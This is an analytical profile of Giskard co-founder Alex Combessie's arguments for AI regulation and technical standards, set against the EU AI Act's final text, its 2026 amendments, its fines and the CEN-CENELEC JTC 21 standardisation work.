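# Alex Combessie on the EU AI Act and Technical Standards for AI

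## Who Alex Combessie is and what the AI Act asks of companies

Alex Combessie is co-chief executive of Giskard, a Paris company that makes software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Between 2021 and 2023 he argued, mostly in short blog posts and interviews, that AI needs binding rules and technical standards comparable to those for bridge-building and accounting. The binding rules are those of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. Combessie founded Giskard with two partners in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the law, and part of the company's business depends on other firms having to comply with it.

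### Career

Combessie (2021), in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, a series of short posts on the company's blog, describes his path from civil engineering at the École des Ponts ParisTech, a French engineering school, through finance at the audit firm EY and the bank Natixis, to software engineering at Dataiku, which sells a data science platform. *Alex Combessie* (2023), his speaker page for a talk on testing machine-learning models at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, instead lists his École des Ponts degree as economics and finance. He also holds master's degrees in data science from ENSAE Paris and in the management of innovation from the University of Toronto. Both accounts of his École des Ponts studies can be true, since students at a civil engineering school may specialise in another subject. The difference matters because Combessie often draws comparisons with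 civil engineering when he talks about the quality of AI.

Combessie's five years at Dataiku are more relevant to his later work. There he built models for large companies, including some in healthcare and financial services, as he told the French cloud provider Scaleway in *AI and the quality conundrum, with Giskard.AI's Alexandre Combessie*. Much of that work involved language processing and time series, which are data recorded over time, such as sales or sensor readings. His more recent speaker biography, ai-PULSE's *Alex Combessie*, dates his interest in testing to this period, when he saw how AI systems tend to break once companies start using them. Models got worse without anyone noticing, security holes stayed hidden, and evaluations missed the failures that mattered.

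### Giskard's product and its money

Combessie's best-known partner in the company is Jean-Marie John-Mathews, now the other co-chief executive. John-Mathews has a doctorate in AI ethics and used to audit AI for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Two of the three founders came from Dataiku and one from Thales, the French defence and electronics group.

Giskard gives away part of its software as open source and sells an enterprise version to larger companies that need to audit their models. A data scientist connects a model, and the software scans it for weaknesses, such as markedly worse predictions for one group of customers than for the rest. It then generates tests, which the team can run again whenever the model changes. Early versions dealt mainly with models that work on tables of data, which are typically used in credit scoring and fraud detection. A second version, in late 2023,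 extended the tests to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Giskard now presents itself as a "testing & protection platform for AI agents" and counts BNP Paribas, Michelin and the medical booking service Doctolib among its users. Compliance remained a separate product line, at least for a time. In a recruitment text posted on the French jobs site Welcome to the Jungle some time after May 2024, Giskard described two product teams, one for the quality and safety of language models and one for "AI Compliance".

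Giskard raised its first outside money, €1.5 million, from private investors in December 2022. The venture capital firm Elaia led the round, joined by Bessemer Venture Partners and several individual investors, according to Tech.eu's *Helping keep quality in AI industry job one, Giskard raises €1.5 million* (2022).

Giskard's next funding, about €3 million in 2023, was public money, and the company has given two accounts of its source. Giskard's *History, Vision & Values* credits only the European Commission and gives the purpose as building an online platform "to automate compliance with the upcoming EU AI regulation". The company's news item announcing the money named both the Commission and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. The Commission certainly contributed, since *Quality Assurance for AI*, the project's record in the EU research database CORDIS, places it under the European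 Innovation Council. The funding line was "blended finance", which combines a grant with an investment in the company. Bpifrance's contribution is less certain. The announcement is probably the better source, because it dates from the time of the award and the company wrote the other account at least a year later. Techleap's *Giskard*, an entry in a startup database, lists a grant of €2.5 million, which would leave room for a second contributor, but the entry is weak evidence. In 2024 Bpifrance provided a separate €3 million grant for research on language models with Mistral AI and other French partners.

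In its application for the EU project, Giskard said it aimed to become the leading European supplier of software that prepares organisations for the AI Act, and cited its membership of AFNOR, the French national standards body. By June 2024 it had built automatic bias detection, a catalogue of ready-made tests and a generator of artificial data for unusual cases, and had filed two patents. Its report to the Commission lists "advocating for supportive regulatory frameworks for AI, including laws and standards" among the things the product needs to succeed further. Combessie's public case for regulation may well be sincere, but it also serves his company's commercial interest.

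### Which systems the Act covers, and who answers for them

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems whose intended use makes them high-risk face the strictest duties short of a ban, and must meet a long list of requirements before they go on the market. Some other systems have transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and companies that offer image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. Most remaining systems, such as spam filters, face hardly any specific duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their own products.

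Nearly everything Combessie has said about the Act concerns high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive fields of use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises these as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list covers software that ranks job applicants and software that scores a person's creditworthiness. Lawyers call Annex III systems "stand-alone" systems. A provider can avoid the classification if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

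AI can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists existing EU laws on products such as medical devices. This applies if the AI is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, narrowed this category when they amended the Act in July 2026. Under their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that only assists the user or improves performance does not count as fulfilling a safety function, but it may still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and placed it under its own sectoral rules.

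Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers in everyday terms as the developers and deployers as the users. A company can also be the provider of a system it uses itself. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, but it is a provider if it builds one for its own loan officers and puts it into service under its own name. When a bank tests its scoring model with Giskard's software, Giskard is neither the provider nor the deployer of that model, and the bank is still responsible for it.

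### From legal requirement to CE marking

The Act uses the mechanisms of EU product safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and kettles. A company that wants to sell software for scoring loan applicants, for example, must ensure that it has an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, among other things. The Act gives no figure and prescribes no test, so the word "appropriate" alone gives an engineer little guidance.

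Technical standards are supposed to close the gap. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The standards for AI are mainly the responsibility of JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Citation in the Official Journal creates what Data Protection Report (2026) calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to show by other means that its system is accurate and robust enough, with no assurance that a regulator will agree.

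The company must also run a quality management system, meaning the written policies, procedures and responsibilities that keep its AI systems compliant over time. Before a system is sold or used, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most other stand-alone uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Even for biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose to do the assessment itself. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body.

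Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to show that the product meets EU law and may be sold throughout the single market. The loan-scoring software can reach this point without an outside inspection. The evidence consists of the provider's own tests and documents, which partly explains why a company like Giskard sees a market here.

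### The timetable now in force

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the standards were late and national authorities were being appointed slowly. They argued that without standards, the cost of compliance would have risen too far to justify keeping the original schedule.

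The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates and sets out the rest of the schedule:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the Act |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first bans, duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for the rules that already apply |
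| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generators |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

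A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring software vendor that rarely changes its product could therefore remain exempt from the Act's central duties well after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

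### Combessie's statements and the final text

Combessie's public record on this is short. The post on standards came first, on 23 September 2021. On 6 October he argued for regulation in another post in the same series, prompted by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's testimony to the US Senate. Both posts appeared within six months of the Commission's proposal, before either Parliament or Council had settled a position on it.

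A television interview with the French business channel BFM Business followed in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already in the news. Giskard published the transcript as *Managing AI Risks in MLOps*. TechCrunch's *Giskard's open-source framework evaluates AI models before they're pushed into production* (2023) appeared on 14 November, and the conversation with Scaleway dates from December. Scaleway's article mostly paraphrases him and quotes him directly only near the end, so some of the opinions in it may not be his. It also describes the Act as "passed early December", but the legislators had reached only a provisional agreement that month (European Commission, 2024). They signed the final text in June 2024.

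All of these statements concern a draft of the Act, and the fines changed before it was adopted. On television, Combessie said the fines would be 6% of a company's global revenue, and calculated that a firm with revenue of €10 billion could be fined €600 million. Six per cent was the highest rate in the Commission's proposal. The adopted Act raises the maximum to 7%, but only for banned practices. For breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, the maximum for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same firm would risk at most €300 million.

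## Why Combessie favours regulation, and what it costs startups

Combessie argued for regulating AI in a short blog post for fellow data scientists on 6 October 2021. He wrote that regulation can reduce the harm from faulty or biased algorithms, restore trust between AI professionals and the public, and improve the profession's own work. The only drawback he considers is that regulation might make data scientists' work less productive and less fun, and he believes "quite the contrary". He does not discuss what compliance might cost a small company.

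### Bias and the incentive to fix it

Combessie's first reason is that biases and defects are technically avoidable, but companies such as Facebook will not invest enough in avoiding them unless the law pushes them to. To support the claim that these problems are avoidable, Combessie relies on a sentence from Frances Haugen's testimony, "These problems are solvable." Haugen was talking about Facebook, and her statement does not show that a bank can solve the problems of a credit-scoring model.

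Some of those problems are avoidable. If a model does badly on older applicants because few of them appear in the training data, the bank can collect more data. In other cases the bank has to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose 20% of applicants in one group would default and 40% in another. In each group, the model rejects three-quarters of the people who would default, and three-quarters of the people it rejects would have defaulted. The groups are equal on those two measures. But out of 1,000 applicants in the first group, the model wrongly rejects 50 of the 800 who would have repaid, or about 6%. Out of 1,000 in the second group, it wrongly rejects 100 of the 600 who would have repaid, or about 17%. Unless the model predicts perfectly, the bank can only close that gap by giving up equality on one of the other two measures.

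EU privacy law can also make bias harder to correct, because a company has to measure a bias first, and for that it may need data on ethnicity or health, which the law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same safeguards.

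The second premise, about incentives, holds for some failures but not others. Companies already have good reason to prevent errors that lose them money. Combessie's own example, from his conversation with Scaleway, is the American property company Zillow, which let an algorithm price homes and lost more than $500 million in six months. The losses made the problem clear to Zillow without a regulator.

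Combessie's case for regulation is strongest where the people harmed by an AI system may never learn of it. When a bank's model wrongly turns down creditworthy applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, justifies having rules partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to judge whether it treated them unfairly. If nobody complains, the bank loses little by leaving the bias in place.

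Still, the law only creates an incentive where it applies. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) warned in April that the delay, together with the exemption for systems already on the market, could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the high-risk duties. Legislators adopted the delay three months later and kept the exemption. A vendor with an exempt system now has a reason not to redesign it.

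### Trust, and the example of other professions

Combessie supports his claim about trust only with his own experience. When he entered the industry, seven years before the post, most people around him were excited about AI. By 2021, people outside the industry were "defiant" about his work (he probably meant distrustful, as in the French *défiant*), and colleagues were thinking of changing careers.

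The drafters of the Act reasoned in much the same way. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, described their thinking to the investor Rhys Spence, who reports it in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. The dominant view was that people are more likely to adopt AI they can trust, so regulation would speed up adoption. Mazzini calls this a compelling theory that "might prove true". *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, published by Axios, reports that European commissioner Magnus Brunner was still making the argument in 2026, when he told an audience in San Francisco that the Act's "guardrails" build trust. None of the three men cites data. The theory can't be tested directly until the high-risk duties apply, and even then it may be hard to separate the effect of the law from people's experience of the products.

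Combessie's third reason is that civil engineers work under strict rules and keep designing new structures, while investment professionals keep finding new ways to finance growth. Both examples show that a regulated profession can innovate, but not that the rules make it innovate more or better. Finance is an awkward example, since the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis were also a new way of financing things. Civil engineering is closer to what Combessie wants, but its rules are based on physics and long experience of how structures fail. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam, but nobody can yet calculate in the same way how a hiring model will treat applicants unlike those in its training data.

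He then brings up software engineering, which seems to count against him. It "is not highly regulated", he writes, yet it developed quality assurance, agile methods and test-driven development, in which programmers write the test before the code. AI developers might do the same without a law. Combessie does not answer this objection, and says only that regulation is "perhaps" an opportunity to develop "AI craftsmanship". The point about incentives offers an answer. When ordinary software crashes, customers complain to the company that made it, so the company has a reason to test. But a biased model can keep working well for the company that uses it. Software's record is therefore a good reason to expect AI developers to get better at preventing crashes and costly errors, but a much weaker reason to expect them to look for discrimination unprompted.

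### The €600 million fine

On BFM Business, Combessie described a €600 million fine for a company with €10 billion in revenue as a risk "that we help to avoid", according to Giskard's transcript.

The 6% rate behind that figure was a fair reading of the Commission's proposal. According to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), the rate applied to breaches of the data requirements for high-risk systems as well as to banned practices. A bank whose scoring model discriminated because of poor training data could therefore have been fined at that rate. But according to the draft-stage commentary *Fines/Penalties*, the Council had already moved away from this by the time Combessie spoke, and Parliament did so a few months later. Article 99 sets the adopted rates, and the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII Penalties* reproduces it as amended in 2026.

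| Version | Banned practices | Data requirements, high-risk systems | Most other high-risk duties | Misleading the authorities | Maximum for a data breach at a €10 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 2% | €600 million |
| Council position, December 2022 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 2% | €400 million |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% | €400 million |
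| Act as it now stands | 7% | 3% | 3% | 1% | €300 million |

The same company could be fined up to €700 million, more than Combessie said, if it did something the Act bans, such as using AI to read its employees' emotions at work. In December 2023, Scaleway's article still gave 6% as the rate of fines for high-risk systems, although neither Parliament nor the Council wanted that rate at the time.

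A maximum fine is also different from an expected fine, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its likely size. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 2% chance each year of being fined one-tenth of the €300 million maximum. Its expected fine is then €600,000 a year, a thousandth of the figure on television. Nobody knows the real numbers yet, because the duties start in December 2027 and no authority can fine a company for breaching them before then.

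Article 99 lists what authorities must weigh when they set a fine, including how serious the breach was, how many people it harmed, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, how far it cooperated, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. A company could show them a record of careful testing, which gives Combessie's sales argument some support. But the record could also hurt the company if the tests revealed a bias and it released the model anyway, because it would then find it hard to plead ignorance.

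For small and medium-sized enterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than 250 employees), the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, not the higher. A startup with a turnover of €2 million that breaches the high-risk duties therefore risks at most €60,000 instead of €15 million. In the 2021 proposal the higher figure applied to everyone, so the same startup could in theory have faced a fine of €30 million.

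### Do the rules slow startups down?

On competitiveness, Combessie told Scaleway that testing systems that data scientists can easily integrate make compliance as easy as possible, "so that regulation is possible without slowing down innovation". He claims that good tools can keep the burden of compliance small.

That is plausible for testing, which software can largely automate. But a startup that sells hiring software must also work out whether the Act classes its product as high-risk, set up a quality management system, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. Tools can help with the paperwork, but a person still has to make the legal judgements and take responsibility for them.

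Mazzini thinks the Act favours large companies, which have the money and lawyers to absorb these costs, because it is based on "a one-size-fits-all level of responsibility". Small firms do get lower fees for conformity assessments, simpler templates and access to regulatory sandboxes, but he thinks these measures leave most of the burden in place. He would have preferred duties that depend on a company's turnover, with "real, courageous exemptions" for small firms, and a much shorter list of high-risk uses. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, the first part of the Brighteye VC interview, he warned that compliance costs "could be prohibitive" for startups.

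Combessie gives no figures for the cost of compliance, but if it were €200,000 for every provider (an invented number), it would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup with €2 million and 0.002% of the revenue of the €10 billion company in his example. The argument from incentives is weaker for that startup, because its maximum fine is €60,000, so on the fine alone it would be cheaper to ignore the law. Small firms probably face stronger pressure from authorities, who can order a system off the market, and from large customers, who may refuse to buy one that doesn't comply.

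Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi take the opposite view. Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Tamkivi is a venture investor. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* that ordinary bureaucracy is what holds European startups back. A founder in Estonia can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200, while in Belgium the notary alone costs more than €1,000 and the process can take weeks. Hiring, raising money and selling across borders are harder still, because each country has its own requirements.

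On AI, however, Uuk and Tamkivi mostly defend the rules for general-purpose models, which by their count affect about ten very large companies. Those companies can afford safety tests. Mazzini worries about small firms that sell software for hiring or lending and face the high-risk duties, and Uuk and Tamkivi say little about that concern. Both sides could be right, since the Act may be a real burden on some startups without being the main reason Europe has so few large AI companies.

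Csernatoni (2025) comes close to that view in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe. She blames fragmented markets, dependence on American cloud providers and, above all, a shortage of capital. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States. She concedes, though, that Europe's reputation for strict rules puts off founders and investors, whether or not it is deserved. In the French supplement *100/IA/Europe*, one founder, Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, calls the Act a disaster.

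None of them measures what compliance costs a startup, so Combessie's claim that tools can keep the cost low and Mazzini's claim that it could be prohibitive both remain untested.

### What the 2026 law changed for small firms

Mazzini was describing the Act before the 2026 amendments, which partly addressed his concerns. All small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) can now set up a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to microenterprises, the smallest firms. Parliament and the Council also extended several forms of relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category, so that a growing business does not face the full burden at once. These companies now get the lower cap on fines too, except for banned practices. Both SMEs and small mid-caps have simpler documentation duties and will get priority access to a new EU-level sandbox.

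The amendments did not create the exemption Mazzini wanted. A five-person company that sells a high-risk hiring system must still meet the same accuracy, data quality and human oversight requirements as a multinational. This is easy to defend from a job applicant's point of view, because a biased rejection does the same harm whether a small company or a large one wrote the software.

Searches turned up no public comment by Combessie on the delay or the simplification, either when the Commission proposed them in 2025 or after they became law.

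### His commercial interest

Combessie's commercial interest in the Act matters more for some of his claims than for others. Anyone can check his argument that companies neglect harms they don't pay for, and it would be just as good coming from someone with nothing to sell. But his statements that testing tools make compliance easy and that Giskard helps companies avoid fines need outside evidence, because he is vouching for his own product. His interest may also help explain why he chose the top rate and a €10 billion company for television, although he did not invent the 6% rate.

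His concern about AI seems to predate his business. In the 2021 post, he recalls writing about the need for a Hippocratic oath for data scientists in 2017, four years before he co-founded Giskard. An oath is a much weaker remedy than a law, so this is better evidence that he sincerely worried about AI than that he favoured regulation.

Giskard's pitch has since changed. Combessie's speaker biography for AI Week, an Italian conference, calls it an "AI security company" that helps large European businesses control the risks of generative AI, and does not mention the Act. If customers now buy the software mainly for security, he has less to gain from strict rules than he did in 2021.

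## Technical standards and Giskard's part in writing them

Combessie's September 2021 post on standards takes its examples from three fields he had studied or worked in. Structural engineers double-check every calculation for a bridge against strict construction standards. Auditors verify a company's books against accounting standards. Before a team releases software, senior engineers review the code and quality specialists check how much of it the tests cover. He writes that AI has no established quality standards because the industry is young, and standards take time to appear and catch on.

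Combessie writes that standards are coming, which he calls good news. He names LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and ISO 42001, an international standard, then still a draft, on managing AI within an organisation. He does not mention the AI Act.

### How far the comparison holds

In all three examples, a second person checks the work. The Act often requires less, since providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems assess their own products. This is closer to software review, where the reviewers usually work for the same company as the developers, than to an audit.

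The bigger problem is deciding what the second person would check against. A bridge code can state how much load a beam must carry, but fairness has no equivalent figure. Because a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, a standard would have to settle which measure counts and how large a gap is acceptable. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, notes that the EU is asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a 2025 set of slides by Davenport, the head of one of the committee's working groups, shows this difficulty in its outline of the planned standard on bias. The entry for one clause reads "Measures of bias (help welcomed)".

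In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues that such choices involve values even when they look technical. In her view, standards bodies avoid the hard choices by staying general, and end up repeating the ethical principles they were supposed to make concrete. She proposes standards for particular uses instead of for all AI. That would bring AI closer to Combessie's first example, because a standard for credit scoring could specify a measure of fairness that would make no sense for medical imaging.

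Combessie's best comparison is probably with accounting, whose rules, such as how to value a company, are conventions rather than findings from measurement. If accountants could agree on conventions, AI developers could too, without first needing a science like the physics of beams. But agreement is likely to be harder to reach and more political for AI, because a fairness threshold determines which applicants are harmed by a model's mistakes.

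### What the committee has finished

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, so the work had begun when Combessie wrote his post. The European Commission sent its first formal request for standards in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, after the Act became law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects for the standards: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

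The committee missed its first deadline, 30 April 2025. A dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later. Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

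Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards as they stood in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and a catalogue entry on cybersecurity from the German standards body DIN (2026) each cover one draft and add dates for its enquiry, the stage at which countries comment and vote. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

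| Subject | Standard | Latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | German enquiry period ended July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
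| Datasets, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision), ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard covers only Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". A bank that follows the standard can presume that its procedures comply, but must still show by other means that its scoring model is accurate and robust.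 Five years after Combessie's post, Europe is still writing most of the standards for AI systems themselves.

Robustness is roughly a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are somewhat unexpected, which is close to what Giskard's software tests. In December 2025 the committee planned to send a joint draft on accuracy and robustness to enquiry in February 2026, but it later split the two subjects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project and lists no draft. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal nearly a year after its enquiry began. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

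Ilyes Azouani, who directs an AI testing laboratory and contributes to the robustness standard, says it should have providers define where their system is meant to work, test unusual cases, and set stability thresholds based on how much risk is acceptable. One lender might decide, for example, that a €10 difference in stated income should never turn an approval into a rejection, while another might choose €50. Both would use the same method but set their own pass marks, whereas a bridge code sets a common one. This may cause trouble with the Commission, whose checklist for harmonised standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

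### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Combessie's hopes for ISO 42001 were common in France at the time. The French standards body AFNOR consulted 260 organisations in the summer of 2021 for a roadmap on AI standards. According to the French news site ActuIA, the roadmap treated the future ISO 42001 as a possible harmonised European standard.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that by May 2024 the Commission's AI Office had indicated that the standard did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. Because the standard is not cited in the Official Journal for that purpose, certification to it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

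The Commission's two reasons concern the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. The ISO standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can apply to its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO standard, a bank assessing its lending model could therefore put lawsuits and lost customers at the top of its risk register, but under the Act it has to start with the applicants the model might wrongly reject.

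The differences also affect everyday duties such as logging, which the law firm Freshfields compares in *EU AI Act unpacked #10* (2024). Under the ISO standard, a company largely chooses the stages at which its system records events, as long as they include the period of use. The Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of logging throughout its lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The ISO standard also does not require a declaration of conformity, CE marking or reporting to European authorities. Freshfields still considers it a valuable starting point, and a company that already follows it will have done some of the groundwork.

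CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry in November 2025, aiming to adopt it unchanged as a European standard. Adoption alone would not make it a harmonised standard, though a company that sees "EN" in front of the number could easily assume that it is one.

### What AFNOR membership allows

The strongest evidence of Giskard's part in this work is the CORDIS record of its EU project, which describes the company as "a member of AFNOR". The record mentions no role in JTC 21, and no known public source shows Combessie or Giskard holding a seat or drafting text there. This is weaker evidence that they had no role than it would be for a parliamentary committee, because JTC 21's membership list is not public, and even its internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national body that appointed them. But a company that sells compliance software would have good reason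 to advertise such a role.

AFNOR membership can give a company a part in the work of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC, rather than individual companies, vote on standards. A French company can join AFNOR's committee on AI and try to shape the comments and the vote that France submits. AFNOR can also appoint one of the company's employees as an expert to JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts. Membership may therefore involve anything from reading documents to writing them, and the CORDIS record does not show how much of this Giskard does.

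A company can comment on a finished draft without joining AFNOR, because the public enquiry is open to anyone in a member country, but by then it may be too late to change the first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary fast track for the delayed AI standards, which lets them skip the final vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so early access matters considerably more for drafts that skip the final vote. EN 18286 did go through a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

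Arnault Ioualalen, the chief executive of Numalis, another company that sells software for testing AI, edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and contributes to JTC 21's work on robustness. Nobody has documented a similar role for Giskard. Numalis expects the European standard to rely heavily on the ISO/IEC series, and Azouani also describes the series as the standard's basis. Numalis's product analyses robustness, so the company stands to gain if the standard favours methods it already sells. It also knows more about those methods than most of the people who will have to apply them, which is the usual argument for letting such companies help write standards.

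### Who has influence over the drafts

In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports the group's finding that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% in total. The Commission cites a 2025 survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independent, but neither shows whose wording gets into the text.

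Gornet, who also thinks large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards organisations, interviewed experts from JTC 21 for her thesis. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part. The interviews are good evidence of unequal resources, but they cannot show how many seats the multinationals hold.

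Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, conducted in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI and will have to use the standards, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They found concern about an imbalance in the committees and about costs for startups. The sample consists of leading organisations, so the study may understate the difficulties of a five-person firm. One of the three researchers runs an AI testing company and so has much the same commercial interest as Combessie.

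Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to take charge where standards are politically contentious by issuing its own "common specifications". The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their argument that well-resourced companies can otherwise weaken protections to suit themselves. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to issue common specifications for AI. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because they would exclude AI providers and their expertise. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in November, but encouraged the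 Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

Critics also object that companies must pay to read rules they are expected to follow. DIN (2026) charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. Ten standards at that price would cost about €1,500, a nuisance for a startup but small next to the cost of the staff time needed to apply them. The paywall probably matters more to researchers and people turned down by an AI system, who have no business reason to pay. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this finding applies to a standard once it has cited it, so EN 18286 should now qualify, but drafts do not.

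### Bringing in small firms

Small companies have more of a voice in JTC 21 than you would expect from the head counts. Small Business Standards, an association that represents them, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and that group produced EN 18286. The association receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for all its standards work. A separate EU programme, StandICT.eu, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards, and AFNOR has been using EU money to prepare training for current and future members of JTC 21.

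The trade union confederation ETUC receives EU funding too, but still complained in a January 2026 presentation that "only 'professional' standardizers can afford to participate". It added that its formal right to give an opinion on a standard has little force, because the national bodies hold the votes (ETUC, 2026).

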